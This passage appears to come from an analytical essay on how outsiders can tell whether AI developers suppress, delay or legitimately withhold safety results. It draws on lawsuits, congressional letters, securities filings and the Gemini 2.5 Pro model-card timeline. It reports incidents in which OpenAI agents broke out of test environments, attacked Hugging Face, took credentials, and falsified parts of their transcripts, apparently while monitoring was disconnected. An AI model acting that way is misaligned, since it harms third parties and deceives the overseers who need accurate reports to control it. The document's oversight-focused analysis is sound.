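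Families have also sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI over suicides and other harm to young people. They usually start with the conversations on a child's phone or computer, which they already have. Their first complaint may therefore contain no internal company documents. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine alleged that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. The Washington Post had reported on a rushed week of testing a year earlier, so the complaint was not independent confirmation. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

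If a case like this goes far enough, discovery can produce evidence about the allegation, such as a test schedule or an employee's email. Several families' lawsuits against Character.AI will not get that far, because the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle them. A settlement can be the right choice for a grieving family, but it can leave the public with only the accusations.

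### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress can question a company without a lawsuit. On August 10, 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Greg Casar and 28 other representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked it to publish its logs of the incident by August 24. Their letter, published by Casar's office, also raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and asked how OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards against misalignment now that its models clearly had long-range autonomy.

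OpenAI answered on August 31. Casar called the reply insufficient two days later, in a second letter from the Office of Representative Casar. He said that OpenAI hadn't released the logs and had pointed him to its talk at the Black Hat conference, a blog post, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports from two other companies. By his account, it had not answered questions about:

- how often its models had reached the internet from training or test environments without authorization
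- whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests
- how it had classified the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, and whether the required safeguards were in place
- how often its internal models had exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took

Casar is a critic of OpenAI, so his summary of its reply isn't neutral, but his list is still useful to outsiders because it records which facts the company had a clear opportunity to provide. The second item is a claim that Reuters had attributed to an anonymous source. Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" it. His letter didn't settle whether the claim was true, but it made the question harder to overlook.

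California investigated much the same subject as the fourth item, with stronger legal powers. The state says its investigators got OpenAI to acknowledge more than 80 incidents, while 29 members of Congress apparently got no number. The comparison is rough because California's count covers only testing, and Casar asked about every internal use of the models over a year. An attorney general can take a company to court. Individual members of Congress can't compel an answer, and a committee subpoena normally requires the support of the chair or a majority.

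Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter with seven questions on September 9, with answers due on September 24. In the best of them, he asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had learned of the breaches and whether the board or the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A rejected recommendation could show that OpenAI knew about a danger and decided not to act, and its date would show when. He also asked for a list of every website the agents had used to coordinate.

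Such letters are evidence of what lawmakers want to know, but their factual claims need checking. Blumenthal and Casar, for example, gave different periods for the data that OpenAI had let the outside investigators study. A company's failure to answer a question also isn't good evidence that the answer would look bad, because a company that expects to be sued has reason to say as little as possible, even about facts that would help it.

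### What companies tell investors

A company writes its own securities filings, but it has a strong legal reason to mention bad news. A company that offers shares to the US public has to file a prospectus describing its business and the main risks to it. If the prospectus contains a false statement or omits something important to investors, buyers can sue, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. After the offering, the company has to file regular reports.

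Anthropic is now a listed company, so outsiders can compare what it tells investors with what it publishes in its system cards. They would:

1. list every safety risk in the prospectus and later reports
2. note whether the company describes each as something that might happen or something that has happened
3. look for the same event or test result in the system cards and risk reports from before the filing date
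4. ask the company about anything that appears in only one of them

Companies often describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered a bug that had exposed the private data of users of Google+, its social network, but didn't announce it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October, and shareholders sued. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed important parts of the suit to proceed, partly because warning investors that something could happen may mislead them if it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

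This comparison has a serious limitation for AI safety, because a company has to tell investors what matters to the value of their shares, and a dangerous result may not affect that value much. For instance, a model that gives good advice about pathogens might gravely endanger the public but barely affect the business if the company can block the requests. Prospectuses also tend to list so many risks that a vague sentence about misbehaving models reveals almost nothing.

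Shareholders' lawsuits reflect the same priorities. In August 2026, a shareholder accused Microsoft's leaders of promoting its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company violated copyright law and fell behind its competitors (Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*). The allegations are unproven and concern business performance more than safety. US law usually pauses discovery in such cases until the judge has decided whether to dismiss them, so shareholders have to base their complaints on public documents, press reports and the accounts of former employees. This makes it hard to sue over a finding nobody outside the company has heard of.

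## Telling suppression from delay, disorganization and legitimate secrecy

An outsider who has good reason to think that a developer has an unpublished result still has to work out why it is unpublished. Suppression is the most serious explanation, but the developer may instead be late in publishing, have lost track of the result, or have a good reason to keep it secret. It may also never have had the result. These explanations lead to different predictions, some of which outsiders can check.

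### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | What is missing | Internal records | Answer when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Good results on time, bad ones late or never | Mostly unfavorable results | A finished result and a decision to hold it back | Vague, narrow or changing |
| Delay | All results of one kind are late, then appear | Good and bad results alike | Unfinished tests or drafts at release | A date, which the company roughly keeps |
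| Disorganization | Irregular | Whatever nobody was responsible for | Lost files, conflicting versions | Different staff give different answers |
| Ignorance | Nothing until the company finds out | Tests it never ran, incidents it never noticed | Nothing before the discovery | "We didn't know," with a date when it learned |
| Legitimate secrecy | Steady, often permanent | Hazardous, private or commercially sensitive details, good or bad | A reason written down at the time | It admits that something is missing and explains why |

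Delay and suppression are the hardest to tell apart, because a bad result can cause an innocent delay. A team may spend three weeks looking for a mistake in the test after an alarming score, but publish a reassuring one at once. Bad results would then come out later on average, even though nobody had decided to hide any. The delay becomes suppression if the company has finished checking and still holds the result back because of how it will look.

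Outsiders can easily overlook ignorance as a reason for a developer's silence, since they tend to assume that a company knows what its models do. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

### Questions that separate them

An outsider can start by checking whether favorable results of the same kind are equally late. Scores on coding and mathematics tests are usually ready on launch day because the marketing depends on them, so their early release is weak evidence about why a biology result is missing. It would be much stronger evidence of suppression if a reassuring biology result came out on launch day and an alarming hacking result did not.

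It also matters whether the company had the final result before it released the model. Safety reports rarely give test dates, but the exact version of the model can be a clue. An outsider can also ask for the date, which a company that is merely late has no reason to withhold.

Secrecy usually justifies leaving out details, but it much less often justifies leaving out the conclusion. If a developer publishes neither a model's test score nor whether it was above the danger threshold, an outsider should ask what harm a one-sentence summary would do. The same applies to privacy and trade secrets, since a company can describe an incident without naming the customer.

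A company that promptly gave an unpublished result to a regulator probably wasn't trying to hide it from everyone, though it may still have wanted to keep it from customers. An outside evaluator who saw the result can help more, by saying in a public redaction statement whether anything important is missing.

An outsider should save every explanation the company gives. Explanations often become more detailed as a company investigates, which is normal. It is a worse sign when a company replaces an explanation that outsiders have disproved, as Microsoft did when it confirmed the GPT-4 test in India that it had earlier denied.

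### How late is late in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how much longer unfavorable results take to publish. In 1998, John Ioannidis published a study of 109 trials, mainly of treatments for HIV and related illnesses. The median time from enrolling the first patient to publication was 4.3 years for trials that favored the new treatment and 6.5 years for the others. Five years after the start, most of the favorable trials had been published and most of the others had not, though many of those would be later. Someone who counted the unpublished trials at that point would have greatly overestimated how many would never be published.

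Ioannidis also divided the delay into time before and after submission. After a trial ended, researchers took a median of 1.0 years to submit a favorable result to a journal and 1.6 years to submit an unfavorable one. Journals then took 0.8 years to publish the favorable results and 1.1 years to publish the unfavorable ones. Most of the extra wait for unfavorable results therefore came before submission, but journals added to it. A 2007 Cochrane review by Sally Hopewell and colleagues found a similar gap, with favorable trials appearing after about four to five years and the rest after six to eight.

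These studies show that late results are more likely to be bad news. They don't show that most late results are bad news, and other evidence suggests that poor administration causes much of the lateness. The 2007 US law that made companies post trial results also applies to universities and hospitals, and generally gives them a year after a trial's completion to do so. The FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website run by Ben Goldacre's group and named after that law, checks every trial against its due date and separates those that reported late from those that have not reported. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre published the first full count in 2020.

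| Status in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Reported late | 964 | 23% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36% |
| Total due | 4,209 | 100% |

Of the 2,487 trials that missed the deadline, 39% had reported by the time of the count. Some of the others had only just missed it, so the share that eventually reported was probably higher.

Drug and device companies have the most money at stake in a bad result, yet their odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors that ran many trials also did far better than those that ran few. One would expect this pattern if late reporting were mainly due to a lack of staff to handle the paperwork. But the tracker doesn't record whether a missing result was favorable, so it can't rule out that some sponsors were hiding failures.

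AI developers have no equivalent of the one-year deadline for most of their safety results. California's transparency reports are due by the time a model is released, but they need only summarize the results. For anything beyond those summaries, an outsider has to decide what counts as late.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish one for every major new model, and had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The dates below come mainly from TIME and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

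| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
| April 2 | Google says that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| April 3 | A Google director says the report will come when the model leaves the experimental stage |
| April 16 | Google publishes a short model card without dangerous-capability results |
| April 28 | Google adds those results |
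| May 6 | Google releases the next version |
| May 9 | Google updates the card to cover it |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported mostly favorable results. It included benchmark scores and five automated tests of everyday safety, such as how often the model broke content rules, and the model beat an older one on all five. Google said it had also tested for dangerous capabilities, but it gave no results for those tests and promised a report "coming soon".

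The results Google added twelve days later included the bad news that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. They appear in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) as updated on May 9, with later changes marked. Google's safety framework sets alert thresholds well below the critical level for each danger, as an early warning. The model reached no critical level, but Google thought a revised model might reach the one for cyberattacks within months. The company said it was speeding up its safeguards and would test more often.

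I think the best evidence for delay is that good and bad results of the same kind were equally late. Google did publish the flattering scores first and the alarming hacking result last, as we would expect if it were suppressing bad news. But the same update also contained reassuring results on biological weapons, automated AI research and deception, all below their alert thresholds. If Google already had those results and was hiding only the hacking one, it had every reason to include them in the first card.

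It is less clear whether Google had the results on March 25. On April 2, its spokesperson named two kinds of testing done before release, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", neither of which is dangerous-capability testing. But in the April card, Google listed the dangerous-capability tests among those "held prior to release". In the May card, it moved them to a separate section and dropped the words "prior to release" from the general description. It also wrote there that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that the new one was unlikely to reach a critical level. The edit may mean nothing, but together these details suggest that Google could have launched the model relying on the older tests and finished the new ones afterward.

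Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested on X that Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was thin because the company hadn't finished its testing, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He also suggested that Google might have finished testing but now held its results until a model was available to all users. The April 28 update counts against a strict policy of that kind, because Google still called the model a preview.

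Google's explanations were mostly consistent with one another, but weak. The director, Tulsee Doshi, described an experimental release as a limited one for collecting feedback, but days earlier Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. When critics accused Google of breaking its promises, it called this "inaccurate" and said that it would publish a full report once per model family. None of the statements quoted in these articles cited secrecy as a reason, although the Seoul pledge has an exception for information that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets. Secrecy would have been a weak excuse, because Google later published the hacking scores in detail.

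Google's answer about outside testing was worse. In August, a spokesperson said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI" (the AI Security Institute), and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Most readers would assume that the institute had tested the model before release. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute access only after March 25, so the institute couldn't have vouched for the model's safety at launch.

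Two other facts make suppression less likely. First, Google disclosed that a sister model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse than its predecessor on Google's own tests, producing 4.1% more unsafe text and 9.6% more unsafe image captions, according to OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025). Second, late reports were common that year. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first card.

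Google published the model card for the next version much faster. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced that version on May 6, "a couple of weeks early", and the updated card followed three days later. But Google had repeated only some of the hacking tests, so it had less to write up.

The May card also changed some of the March model's everyday safety scores. The reported improvement fell from 12.6% to 4.3% for instruction following and from 4.2% to 0.8% for safety on images, but rose from 3.6% to 7.0% for safety on text. Google explained that it had new and better tests. Two of these three revisions made the model look worse, so they don't seem to be an attempt to improve the record.

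Delay is therefore the most likely explanation, perhaps because Google released the model before it had finished testing it. Google may still have broken its promises, since a company can fail to honor a commitment without hiding anything. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) accusing Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name outside testers with the dates of their tests. With those dates, outsiders could have answered most of the questions above.

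### Putting numbers on the Gemini case

A late report should change how likely an outsider thinks suppression is, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a safety report is missing, and an outsider puts the chance of suppression at 20%, delay at 50% and legitimate secrecy at 30%, leaving out disorganization and ignorance for simplicity. Within a month, the company publishes a full report that includes a bad result. A company that was suppressing the result would rarely do that, while one that was merely late often would.

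| Explanation | Chance beforehand | Chance of such a report within a month | Product | Chance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Delay | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 86% |
| Legitimate secrecy | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, which is 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly fits the example because its dangerous-capability results came out 26 days after Google called a report "forthcoming".

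If no such report had appeared within the month, the chance of suppression would have risen only from 20% to 27%, because delayed reports are often more than a month late.

The 0.05 figure is the most open to challenge. Journalists were asking about the missing report, and a company that meant to hide a result might give in to that pressure. If such a company would give in 30% of the time, the probability of suppression becomes 18% and the probability of delay 74%. Delay is still the most likely explanation, but an outsider could no longer dismiss suppression.

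A dated internal message could reverse the conclusion if it showed that the result was final before release and that someone held it back because of how it would look. On the original numbers, the odds against suppression are 28 to 1, so new evidence would have to be more than 28 times as likely under suppression as under the other explanations to make suppression the more likely answer. Such a message might well meet that threshold. Two weaker, independent findings could also be enough. If each were six times as likely under suppression, together they would raise its probability to 56%. One might be proof that the company had finished the reassuring tests and the alarming one on the same day and had planned to publish only the reassuring ones. The other might be a tester's sworn account of being told to wait. If the company would give in to pressure 30% of the time, a single finding about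 five times as likely under suppression would be enough.

### DeepMind's publication review

A week after the Gemini release, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

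Most of this is commercial secrecy, so we would expect DeepMind to hold back its best ideas rather than its worst results. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers on the transformer, the Google invention behind today's language models. A paper delayed by a fixed six-month wait should also eventually appear, and outsiders can check whether it does.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the scientists' claim that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse. Commercial secrecy explains this less well, because a rival gains little technical help from learning that Gemini lost a comparison. Embarrassment is the more natural motive. But DeepMind had reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that cared only about looking good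 would have published. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public fight.

In reply, DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws, but gave the affected developer time to fix the flaws first. Allowing time for a fix would be a legitimate reason to delay the work on OpenAI's models, but it wouldn't explain a decision to hold back an unflattering comparison.

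The report somewhat raises the initial probability that a missing DeepMind result was suppressed. It is weak evidence about the Gemini card, because the reported rules concerned research papers and no scientist is known to have said that the company applied them to safety reports. In the April card, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Google removed that promise from the May version, but Google DeepMind later published a separate report of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro.

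### Did OpenAI have to disclose the Hugging Face attack?

Whether a company is late can depend on whether the law set a deadline. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI had revealed it anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* repeated this, stating as fact that none of the summer's breakouts had triggered the law.

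That is right for SB 53's rules on loss of control and catastrophic harm, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small. The deception rule is harder to dismiss. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Politico's report came out around August 21. Five days later, METR and Redwood reported that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The agents were taking a hacking test, not a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and no court has interpreted that requirement.

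It is also unclear whether European law required OpenAI to report the incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but stolen credentials may not be serious enough, and about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not put on the market. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about the German wiki, where its agents did less damage, but it may have done so voluntarily.

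Even if one of these duties applied, OpenAI would have owed the report to the authorities, who would not normally have published it. So neither law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public. The claim that it had no duty to tell anyone is unproven. OpenAI's quick disclosure is some evidence that it wasn't trying to hide its role, but this evidence is weaker because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

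OpenAI has since proposed an amendment to SB 53 that would make developers monitor their models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, but not the 13,000 edits to the German wiki, which anyone could edit without bypassing security controls. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a simpler law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Monitoring would make it harder for a company to say it didn't know about an incident, but outsiders would still need a reporting deadline to tell when the company had been silent too long.
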